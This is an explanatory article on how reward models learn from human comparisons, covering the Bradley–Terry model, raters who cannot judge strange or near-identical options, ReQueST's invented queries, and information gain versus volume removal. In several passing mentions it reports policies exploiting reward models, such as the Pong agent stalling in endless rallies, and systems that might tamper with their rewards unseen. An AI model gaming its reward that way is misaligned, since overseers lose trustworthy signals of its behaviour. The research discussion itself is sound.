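# Which questions human raters can meaningfully answer, and how that limits reward learning

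## How reward models learn from human answers

A reward model gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's reply or a robot's movement. Developers use one when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful reply. A person who reads two replies can often say which is better, so developers pay people, called raters, to make many such judgments. They train the reward model to predict these judgments, then use its scores to train the AI system or to select among its outputs. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

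A query is a question that a developer asks a rater, and the method assumes that raters can answer the queries they get. This assumption is usually fair when the query is about two ordinary replies to an ordinary request. It becomes less reliable as the outputs get stranger, but developers have good reasons to want judgments on strange outputs.

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers also made 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour and used them to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward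 Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces how this line of research extended to text summaries in 2020 and general instruction-following in 2022.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical comparison from a public data set. A user asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred this second reply. The recorded preference includes only which reply won, without a score or a reason.

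To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that A gets 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, of the votes. A gap of 4 predicts 98%, and a gap of zero predicts an even split. Only the difference enters the formula, so rewards of 7 and 5 give the same prediction as rewards of 2 and 0, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

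To fit the rewards, the developer uses the formula in reverse, looking for the rewards that would have made the recorded choices most probable. This procedure is called maximum likelihood. For a single pair with many votes, if a share p of raters chose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1−p)). When 88 raters out of 100 choose A, the gap is ln(88/12), or 1.99, which recovers the gap of 2 almost exactly.

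Real data sets have thousands of pairs with a few votes each, so nobody fits each pair separately. Developers usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole network until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The same network scores every output, so a vote on one pair also shifts the scores of similar outputs, including ones no rater has seen. This makes the reward model useful, but it also means that a meaningless vote affects the scores of outputs outside its own pair.

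### How developers collect the votes

Little is publicly known about how developers collect human preference data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Companies buy comparisons from specialist vendors. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Many newer teams use judgments from AI models instead of human raters, but the mix of human and AI judgments used for the latest leading models is not public. In some domains, developers build comparisons automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

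Some rating scales have five points with "tie" in the middle, while others have an even number of points, which rules out a tie. Even when raters can express degrees of preference, developers often reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

The largest recent public collections come from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that holds 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five of more than 6,400 raters. Raters chose among six degrees of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked that neither response was valid. They could not choose a tie or say that they could not tell. The team discarded every comparison that any rater had marked invalid. For each of the rest, it kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the comparison if those three lay more than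 two points apart. If the remaining votes averaged out to zero, the team published the comparison but left it out of reward-model training.

These steps remove a lot of doubtful data. Agreement between raters on the remaining questions is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. They think raters disagreed on the discarded questions because the task was too subjective or because some raters had missed something important, but it is impossible to tell which from the disagreement alone.

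### When a rater cannot answer

Suppose 100 raters compare two proofs in a branch of mathematics that none of them has studied, and the interface offers only "A" and "B". If they guess, each proof gets about 50 votes, and the best-fitting gap is about ln(50/50), which is zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of zero means that A and B are equally good, and no value means "unknown". The fitted model therefore scores the proofs equally even if one is sound and the other worthless.

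Collecting more votes makes this worse. The standard error of a fitted gap near zero is about 2/√n for n votes, so a hundred guesses constrain the gap to within roughly 0.4 of zero (two standard errors), and ten thousand constrain it to within 0.04. Without any votes on the question, the gap would at least have been left undetermined.

When only some raters are unable to judge a pair of answers, the error is harder to detect. If the true gap is 2 in A's favor, and half the raters guess while the other half judge properly, A's share of the vote falls from 88% to 69% and the fitted gap falls from 2 to 0.8. The data look the same as if all the raters shared a mild preference for A.

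In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that raters often see two outputs as tied when the rewards are close, and that they pick at random if the interface offers no tie option. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes understates the size of every real gap in reward, however much data the developer collects. Their experiments used language models in place of human raters, because human data sets with ties are scarce, so it remains an assumption that people pick at random. Decades ago, statisticians extending the Bradley–Terry model to ties remarked that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" between items whose differences they cannot perceive (quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, 2024).

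A tie button does not solve the problem of the two proofs, because a rater who presses it only because no other option fits still produces a gap of zero. The rater needs a way to decline, which Christiano and colleagues provided in 2017. Their raters could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise separates "Tie" from "Both bad / cannot judge" in its audit protocol. The second label still combines two different reports, since a rater who finds both answers bad has judged them.

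Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a rater has a 10% chance of responding at random on any query. Under that assumption, a gap of 2 predicts 84% of votes for A instead of 88%, and no gap, however large, predicts more than 95%. Because the 10% chance is the same for every query, it accounts for a rater whose attention occasionally slips but not for a particular query on which everyone is guessing.

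All of this assumes that raters who cannot judge the answers will guess evenly. They may instead favour something they can see, such as confident writing, which is worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a labeller "may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong". If most of the 100 raters pick the more confidently written proof, the votes no longer split evenly, and the fitted reward is higher for confident writing.

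### Why developers ask about unusual outputs

Raters judge ordinary outputs best, so asking only about those would be safest, but the answers may not distinguish between competing reward functions. If the accurate replies in everyday use also tend to be the long ones, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length predict nearly the same votes. To separate them, raters have to compare a long inaccurate reply with a short accurate one.

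Training also moves the AI system, called the policy, away from the outputs that raters have seen. Developers adjust the policy to raise its score from the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the policy's outputs gradually stop resembling those the reward model was trained on. The score keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls. The reward model still scores every new output, but these scores are extrapolations, and the raters' comparisons are compatible with many other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

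Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that developers have to gather human feedback throughout training.

Developers can put off asking raters new questions, commonly by adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues propose another method, which refits the reward model on the old comparisons and gives more weight to those whose outputs the current policy would be likely to produce. In their tests on summaries and chat replies, this worked better than standard training and needed no new comparisons. However, their guarantee loosens in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights can grow as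 the policy moves away from its starting point. Reweighting also provides no information about how raters would judge outputs that appear nowhere in the old comparisons.

Cost also pushes developers towards hard questions. Because votes are expensive, a learning algorithm can choose which pairs to ask about, and Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that it should favour near-ties. In their method, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each pair's reward gap. If the whole range lies above zero, the winner is already clear and another vote is mostly wasted. If the range includes zero, the algorithm should keep asking about that pair until it no longer does. The argument assumes that each pair has a real gap and that votes reflect it. When raters can only guess, the range narrows around zero without ever excluding it, so the algorithm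 would keep asking a question that nobody can answer.

Unusual questions may involve synthetic, edited or off-distribution items. A synthetic item is an output or situation that someone generates in order to ask about it, such as a drawing of an unbuilt sofa that a furniture maker shows to customers. An edited item is a rewritten version of an existing output. An edited pair sets the original beside the rewrite, and the two are meant to differ in only one attribute, as when an estate agent shows the same photograph of a room with white walls and with green ones. An off-distribution item is unlike the outputs the model trained on, or unlike anything the rater knows, as a patent application would be for a teacher who has spent twenty years marking school essays. These categories can overlap. For example, a drawing of a sofa with nine legs is both synthetic and off-distribution.

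### Four conditions for a meaningful answer

A vote on any such item carries information about what people want only if four things are true of the rater.

1. The rater can make out the item: she can see or read what the output is and what happens in it.
2. The rater can tell the options apart, because the difference between them is large enough for her to notice.
3. The rater has a preference to report, one that would survive a change in the wording of the question or the order of the options.
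4. The rater can check what the preference depends on. If she wants the code that works, she has some means of finding out which code works.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the usual reading of votes holds when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, when they have stable views about it, and when the interface captures those views without distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply meet these conditions. Their main concern is raters who have no settled view, including those who answer without holding any opinion, a case survey researchers call a non-attitude. They don't separately require that raters be able to check which reply is better, and they should. The raters with the two proofs can read both texts and see that they differ, and they would all prefer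 the sound proof, but they cannot tell which one is sound.

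## Questions built from synthetic behaviour

People can usually recognise an item that comes from ordinary use. They have more trouble with items that an algorithm generates as questions, because the algorithm searches for the most informative item, and that may be an image or video nobody recognises.

Computer scientists were studying invented questions decades before modern reward models. Usually, a learner has to identify an unknown set, such as all images that show a 5, with the help of a teacher who knows which items belong. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined several kinds of question the learner can ask. In a membership query, the learner picks any item and the teacher says whether it belongs to the set. In her poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, so the learner names two hands and the teacher answers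 yes or no. Anyone who knows the rules can answer for any two hands, including hands that rarely turn up in play.

In theory, the freedom to invent questions helps a great deal. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, lists several classes of rule, including finite automata and decision trees, for which mathematicians have proved efficient learning possible only with membership queries, where the learner makes up an example and asks for its label. But Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, argue that existing theory does not adequately capture the difference between inventing questions and choosing them from a pool.

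Angluin thought it might be hard for a system that learns to spot tumours to produce a simulated X-ray with exactly the features it needs to ask about. She suggested that questions in a higher-level description language might work better. A few years later, whether a person could read such an image also became an issue.

### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, used membership queries to train small neural networks. Their method starts with two examples that have different labels, such as images of a 5 and a 7. Each image is a list of pixel brightnesses, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Somewhere on the straight line between the two points, the label has to change. The learner asks the teacher to label the midpoint. If the teacher calls it a 5, the learner next asks about the middle of the half nearer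 the 7. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, so ten questions locate the change to about one part in a thousand. Once the learner has enough such points, it can solve for the plane that separates the two classes.

The method worked very well when the teacher was a program. On two of the larger test problems, it reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while 150 hours of conventional training produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data.

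With images, however, the midpoint between a 5 and a 7 is a pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a faint 5 on top of a faint 7. The later questions are also blends, and they get closer to the point where the label changes. The learner queries these blends because it can already predict how the teacher would label a clear 5.

This can go wrong with a human teacher. Suppose 0 stands for the 5, 1 stands for the 7, and the label changes at 0.62. Suppose also that a person labels a blend reliably only if it lies at least 0.1 away from the change, and otherwise guesses. The learner asks about 0.5 and gets the answer "5", then asks about 0.75 and gets "7". Both answers are correct. The next question is about 0.625, almost exactly on the boundary, and most answers from then on are guesses. The method cannot recover from a wrong answer, because it discards the half of the remaining interval that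 contains the boundary. Its estimate ends up somewhere between 0.52 and 0.72, but after ten questions the method still treats it as accurate to one part in a thousand.

Lang and Baum tried query learning on handwritten digits with human teachers in 1992, and it failed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the algorithm's queries were typically random-looking blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered them very inconsistently. They add that psychologists find people inconsistent about the exact boundaries of concepts in general.

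Bary quotes the original paper, and her account differs in one respect. Lang and Baum expected people to make many errors if images kept flashing up for them to label, so they let each person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". People did badly even though the experimenters had tried to make the task easier. The query method did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional labelled digits. It also did worse than a baseline that put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, so the learner would have done better without the clicks. The query method beat only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint.

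In one of their formal models, Angluin and colleagues let the finished classifier label a blur either way, because no person could be sure of it. But Lang and Baum's learner used people's answers about blurs to place the boundary that decided the label of every ordinary digit, so wrong answers about blurs caused errors on images that people can read.

The result discouraged many researchers from using invented queries, and the most common response was to choose questions from a pool of real examples. Bary thinks they drew too strong a conclusion, because finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and better ones are easy to think of. The algorithm also made no use of further labelled examples. She studied a compromise from 2012 called local queries, in which the learner may change an existing example only slightly, for instance by replacing individual words in a sentence. In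 her experiment on tweet sentiment, people gave extra information in a way that resembled local queries, and the classifier reached better results with fewer examples. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) went back to generated items, but used a program in place of a human expert because every run produced new texts that needed labels.

### ReQueST: building behaviour to ask about

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies invented queries to reward learning with a method called ReQueST. It motivates the method with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train. One person might always save the greater number, while another might refuse to steer the train towards anybody. If one of the tracks is empty, both would do the same thing, so their choices in such cases cannot reveal which rule they follow.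 Their choices would differ only when there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one, but this almost never occurs, so the learner has to invent it.

ReQueST first trains a generative model on recordings of an agent taking random actions. The model learns which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state. It then assigns a likelihood p(τ) to any trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. This likelihood is roughly the probability of the first state multiplied by the probability of each later step.

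The method then uses the generative model to build hypothetical trajectories. A user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label carries a fixed reward (10, −1 and 0 in the driving game). Four neural networks, which start from different random settings, learn to predict the labels, and their average serves as the reward model. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts in the environment only after that, planning its moves to earn the predicted reward.

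An acquisition function J(τ) measures how useful it would be to have the user label a given trajectory. The ideal measure would be how much better the final agent would perform, but this is too hard to compute for realistic problems. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes, and build one trajectory for each in every round:

- Uncertainty is high where the four networks disagree about the label.
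- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward model rates as excellent. Some of it will really be bad, and the user's label corrects the error before an agent can exploit it.
- Low predicted reward finds behaviour that the model rates as unsafe, which ordinary recordings may rarely contain.
- Novelty is high for trajectories far from those the user has already labelled.

In the navigation task, the early reward model had learned that states got better up and to the right, and it wrongly predicted that they kept improving past the goal. Searching for high predicted reward produced queries in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

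An optimiser that maximised J alone could produce almost any image. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so a larger λ penalises implausible trajectories more heavily. Suppose trajectory A has J = 5 and log p = −20, while trajectory B has J = 4 and log p = −5. With λ = 0, A scores 5 and B scores 4, so the user sees A. With λ = 0.1, A scores 5 − 2 = 3 and B scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the user sees B.

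When λ is zero, the optimiser can choose states freely, even if no action leads from one to the next. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the opposite extreme, where the learned dynamics determine every next state, so each step is feasible according to the model. They compared settings of λ in three domains.

| Domain | Difference between training and test | Settings compared | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
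| MNIST, images of handwritten digits | Digits 5–9 in training, 0–4 in the test | A range | An intermediate λ |
| 2D navigation | The agent starts far from a trap in training and near it in the test | 0 and ∞ only | λ = 0 |
| Car Racing, a video game | None | A range | λ = ∞ |

Invented queries had a large advantage in the navigation task. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. But the researchers designed this task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should win. Each query was a single jump from the agent's starting corner to another point on a square map. The agent's top speed was a hundredth of the map's side per step, so a feasible query could not get anywhere near the trap. The invented queries were physically impossible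 but still easy to read, because a dot on a map is equally clear wherever it lies. They are therefore poor evidence about strange images, which may be hard to read.

ReQueST's advantage also depended on the mismatch between training and test conditions. When the researchers evaluated the digit and navigation models under training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as ordinary queries, or worse.

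### Users who could not be confused

Reddy and colleagues give two reasons why feasible queries performed best in Car Racing. Training and test conditions were alike, so strange queries offered little benefit, and strange queries "can be difficult for the user to interpret and label". The second reason cannot explain the result, because a program, not a person, supplied the labels, and it could label any input. It used the true reward function or, for the digits, a classifier trained on the full set of labelled images.

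The researchers therefore inferred that people can't understand the queries at low λ, but did not measure it. The inference is plausible given what happened to Lang and Baum, but the experiment provides no estimate of how much realism a human rater needs.

In an appendix, the researchers report that the optimiser produced "incomprehensible" trajectories in Car Racing even when λ was high. They had to start every query from a real recorded frame and tie each later frame more closely to what the dynamics model could predict. This is their own impression, and they give no count of how many clips they could follow. Still, it suggests that a penalty on implausibility may not be enough to keep a clip understandable. The likelihood comes from a learned model, and an optimiser can find images that this model rates as likely but that look like nonsense to a person.

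In the digit experiment, the reward model did worse without the uncertainty queries, which Reddy and colleagues describe as digits that look "ambiguous but coherent". These digits closely resemble the images that Lang and Baum's subjects could not label reliably. A classifier labelled the queries, so here too nobody knows whether they would have helped with human raters.

How easily a person can answer a query depends on whether they share the reward model's uncertainty. Early in training, the model is uncertain about many things that a person finds obvious, such as whether a car on the grass is off the road. Questions about these are both informative and easy. As the model learns, its remaining uncertainty is increasingly about cases that the person also finds doubtful. Reddy and colleagues suggest that users could stop when the uncertainty queries look ambiguous to them, because the reward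 model has then learned most of what they can teach it. An algorithm that continues past this point collects guesses, as does the search for near-ties that Zhao and Jun recommend.

### A test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent tries to eat three apples in a 3D arena, where one apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them sets its reward.

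Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe. A neural network learned from their recordings to predict how the view changes with each action, and the researchers used the network to generate short videos. A contractor watched each clip and used the mouse to draw a curve over it, called a reward sketch, which was high when the agent was close to an apple and at the bottom when it was close to a hazard. The first round produced 500 sketches of clips with random actions and took eight hours. The second produced 200 sketches in two hours, half of them of clips that the reward model rated highly and half of clips that it rated poorly.

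In the version with the cliff edge, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. The contractors caused all of the remaining falls by mistake while exploring. The agent trained this way ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent acting randomly. The standard agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

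So people can label generated clips well enough to train a fairly competent agent. But the test covered only the milder kinds of query. The researchers left out the uncertainty and novelty functions, and every clip began from a real frame and followed the learned dynamics (λ = ∞). They acknowledge that the approach also assumes people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least the states around it. They consider this reasonable for current tasks but doubt it will hold for future systems that might tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot see.

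The paper gives no figure for how accurate or consistent the sketches were. A single contractor did each round, so the data allowed little comparison of two people's sketches of the same clip. The appendices contain some evidence, mostly about problems with the generated images. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues say that these problems reduced both the quality of the human feedback and the agent's performance. Contractors also found it hard to judge the distance to an apple consistently, and the low fidelity of the clips made this harder.

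The researchers looked for bad sketches by training a small reward model on all of them and inspecting the ones it fitted worst. They corrected the errors, retrained and repeated until they found no more. This catches slips of attention, which stand out from the rest of the data. It would be much less likely to catch a mistake that a contractor made the same way every time, because the model would learn the mistake and fit it well.

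The written instructions had another problem. Contractors were to sketch 0 both when a video was too blurry for them to tell what was happening and when the view was clear but contained no apple. The reward model therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases from the number alone. A tie button creates the same problem when raters also press it because they cannot judge. If blur hid the edge of the arena, contractors would give a neutral score where the instructions called for the lowest possible one. Rahtz and colleagues do not report how often contractors gave a 0 because of blur.

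### Whether better video has solved the problem

Video generators have improved greatly since 2022, and roboticists now use them as world models to predict what a robot's camera would see. In 2026, several groups asked people to judge such videos. Their findings suggest that blur is now a minor problem, but people still disagree about whether what the videos show is physically possible.

Two annotators for *RoboProbe* (2026) checked 761 generated robot videos for violations such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. They could mark a label as unsure, but for three of the five kinds of violation, the researchers set aside only seven videos (fewer than 1%) for this reason. People who feel sure can still be wrong. *RoboGaze* (2026) points out that many failures last only a moment and affect a small part of the picture. For instance, a robot's hand may slip through a cup while the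 rest of the clip looks realistic.

In that study, pairs of annotators with robotics training labelled 914 clips from five generators. They agreed fairly well on whether a clip contained any failure, with a kappa of 0.74 (chance would produce 0). They disagreed most about physical plausibility and visual quality. The labelling scheme includes three categories, which Rahtz and colleagues' contractors lacked, for footage that cannot settle the question.

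Other studies also found relatively low agreement on physics. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) reports that human agreement on generated videos was among its lowest for physical plausibility. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) had three students rate each of 50 videos. Agreement was high overall, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 out of 1, but lowest for physics. The paper also reports a qualitative impression that ratings became more opinionated and noisier when a video broke physical laws. This is about as close as the recent literature comes to the claim that Reddy and colleagues left unmeasured.

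*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) converts the motion in generated videos into commands for a simulated robot and records whether the robot completes the task, so human judgments can be compared with an outcome. Four people rated the videos, including on how well they expected the motion to work. Across the eleven models and variants in the published tables, the average expectation rating correlates with the success rate at about 0.88. People also gave the lowest plausibility ratings to LTX 2.3, the model with the lowest success rate, while two AI judges ranked it first for plausibility. These results are encouraging for human raters, but a reward model learns from individual ratings, and many of those can be wrong even when averages over many videos are accurate.

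Developers already train reward models on labels of this kind. For *WorldPhy* (2026), people scored about 2,000 generated robot videos yes or no on each of seven criteria. When they reported a violation, the language model GPT-6 Astra had to explain it, and if it could not, people looked at the video again. This procedure can catch false alarms but not missed violations, which seem the more likely error because violations may be brief and occupy a small part of the frame.

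A glitch also makes it unclear what the rater should judge. Suppose a cup ends up on the shelf as instructed, but only after passing through the robot's fingers. A rater might call this a success, because the cup is where it should be, or a failure, because no real robot could do it. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge whether the robot succeeded in a generated video. The prompt says that the video may contain artifacts but gives no rule for scoring them, so a human rater with the same instructions would have to invent one.

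All of these videos were also ordinary samples, generated from a scene and a task or a series of actions. ReQueST instead optimises its clips, and in Car Racing this made them incomprehensible. Agreement on ordinary samples therefore probably overstates how well people would agree on optimised queries. Nobody appears to have repeated the λ experiment with human raters, although it would be fairly simple with a modern generator and an "I can't tell" button. Researchers could lower λ step by step and record how often raters press the button or contradict one another.

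## Comparisons between options that look alike

A rater can see two options clearly and still be unable to choose because they hardly differ. Algorithms that pick their own questions tend to produce such pairs. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be her favourite. Cutting this range in half rules out the most candidates, so the robot asks whether she would prefer 4.9 m/s or 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would show whether her ideal is below or above 5 m/s, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

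A choice between 2 m/s and 8 m/s cuts the range at the same point as a choice between 4.9 m/s and 5.1 m/s, but is much easier. Suppose the reward is minus the distance between the robot's speed and the owner's ideal, and her ideal is 3 m/s. The rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 are then −1.9 and −2.1, a gap of only 0.2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she picks the slower speed 55% of the time. The rewards for 2 and 8 are −1 and −5, a gap of 4, and the model's prediction rises to 98%. A rule that measures only how evenly the answers will split gives both questions the same score.

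### Volume removal

Volume removal is a rule of this kind, and it was popular in robotics when Bıyık and colleagues wrote their paper. The learner keeps a large set of candidate rewards, each weighted by how plausible it is. After every answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The volume removed is the resulting drop in total weight, and the learner asks the question with the largest expected drop.

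Let P(A) be the probability of the answer A, averaged over all the candidates. If the rater answers A, a total weight of P(A) remains, so the answer removes 1 − P(A). The expected loss for a choice between A and B is therefore

P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(B)(1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/2, when both are 1/2. No question can therefore score above 1/2. If the robot shows the same clip twice, every candidate predicts an even split, so both probabilities are 1/2 and the question gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues proved in this way that two identical options maximise volume removal, even though the answer provides no information.

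If two candidates start with a weight of 1/2 each, an answer about identical clips reduces both weights to 1/4. This removes half the volume but leaves the two candidates equally plausible.

In practice, the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum, where the options do differ. A better optimiser would choose worse questions, and Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works because the optimisation is imperfect.

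### Subtracting the rater's own uncertainty

Their alternative is information gain, the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the reward. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For an answer with two possible values, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is then

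H(answer) − expected H(answer given the true reward)

H(answer) is high when the learner cannot predict the rater's choice. The quantity subtracted from it is high when her choice would be close to random even if the learner knew exactly what she wanted. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the learner to predict but easy for the rater to give.

Suppose that only two rewards are possible and that they are equally likely. The table compares three pairs.

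| Pair | Chance of choosing A under reward 1 / reward 2 | H(answer) | Expected H(answer given the true reward) | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Correct 90% of the time | 90% / 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits | 0.5 |
| Certain | 100% / 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Volume removal scores all three pairs equally, because A's average probability is 50% in every row. (The published proof averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages. Identical options reach the maximum under both versions, but only the squared averages, which the algorithm computes, make the coin flip and the certain pair equal.)

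The same calculation works for the plates. If the owner's ideal speed is either 3 or 7 m/s, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s provides 0.007 bits of information, while a choice between 2 and 8 m/s provides 0.87 bits, about 120 times as much.

### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two methods on simulated users in four tasks. Information gain learned the reward faster in all of them and led to fewer wrong answers, though only slightly fewer than asking random questions did.

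They then recruited 15 people for two simulations, a driving game and a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 people for a task with a physical Fetch robot that reaches around obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

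People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant in both simulations. Participants in the simulations then watched one behaviour optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain.

These results support the method, but they come from comparing it with a rule that has a known flaw. The test with people did not include random questions, which had performed nearly as well as information gain in the simulated tests. The researchers also asked all participants to rank the features of the task beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. Raters who have not first thought through what they want may find the same questions harder.

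### Letting raters say that two options are about equal

People in these studies had to choose one option. In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "About Equal" button, with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a rater can perceive. If r is A's reward minus B's, the probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − r))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

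When δ is 0, the rater never presses the "About Equal" button and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. When δ is 1, as in the experiments, a rater who sees two equally good options presses the button 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. With a gap of 2 in A's favor, she picks A 73% of the time, B 5% and "About Equal" 22%. The learner can also estimate δ separately for each user.

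The button consistently reduced wrong answers from the simulated users. It also helped volume removal, because identical clips no longer get the highest score when there are three possible answers that are not equally likely.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a study of four-legged robots, provides better evidence on how real people use such a button. Five people each compared 105 pairs of videos with a reference video and said which robot's body height and tilt were closer to it, or pressed "Can't decide". The researchers measured how much closer one robot was than the other. When this gap was small, people declined to answer about 60% of the time, and when it was above 0.4 on the paper's scale, nobody declined. A gap of 0.4 separates a robot in exactly the right posture from one that is 16 cm too high and tilted by 4 degrees, so people remained unsure over quite a wide range.

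When raters did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap size. If the researchers had forced a choice, raters would probably have guessed on many of the pairs they declined. The decline button removed most of these guesses without losing the answers that people could give. But everyone was judging against the same visible target, and raters who have to consult their own taste may be worse at knowing when they cannot answer.

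Some methods do not distinguish ties from pairs that a rater could not judge. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for teaching robots from comparisons, records an incomparable pair as half a vote for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did for ties. Kadokawa and colleagues also use one label for "equally preferable" and "difficult to rank", but they exclude these pairs when fitting the reward and use them only to predict which future pairs people will be able to judge.

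### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain to account for burdens such as the rater's time. The learner stops when even the best question scores below zero. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, it stops once every question's expected information gain is below 0.1 bits.

The proof relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal. On average, each question in a list adds no more than it would have if the learner had asked it first, so if the best single question is not worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost.

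This argument covers lists of questions that the learner fixes in advance. If the learner instead chooses each question after hearing the last answer, the rule can stop too early, because an answer of little value in itself may show which question to ask next. A similar problem affected another 2019 result, a guarantee that choosing the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) withdrew that guarantee in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* because information gain lacks the mathematical property it requires.

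### Hard questions that the formula counts as easy

Under information gain, how hard a question is for the rater depends only on the modelled rewards. A pair is hard to compare if the rewards are close and easy if they are far apart. In the plate example, a choice between 0 and 10 m/s scores even higher than one between 2 and 8 over the whole range of possible ideal speeds. But a robot at 0 m/s never reaches the plate, and one at 10 m/s would probably smash it. If the owner's ideal is 3 m/s, the model predicts a confident answer, but she may think both robots are useless and have no view on which is worse.

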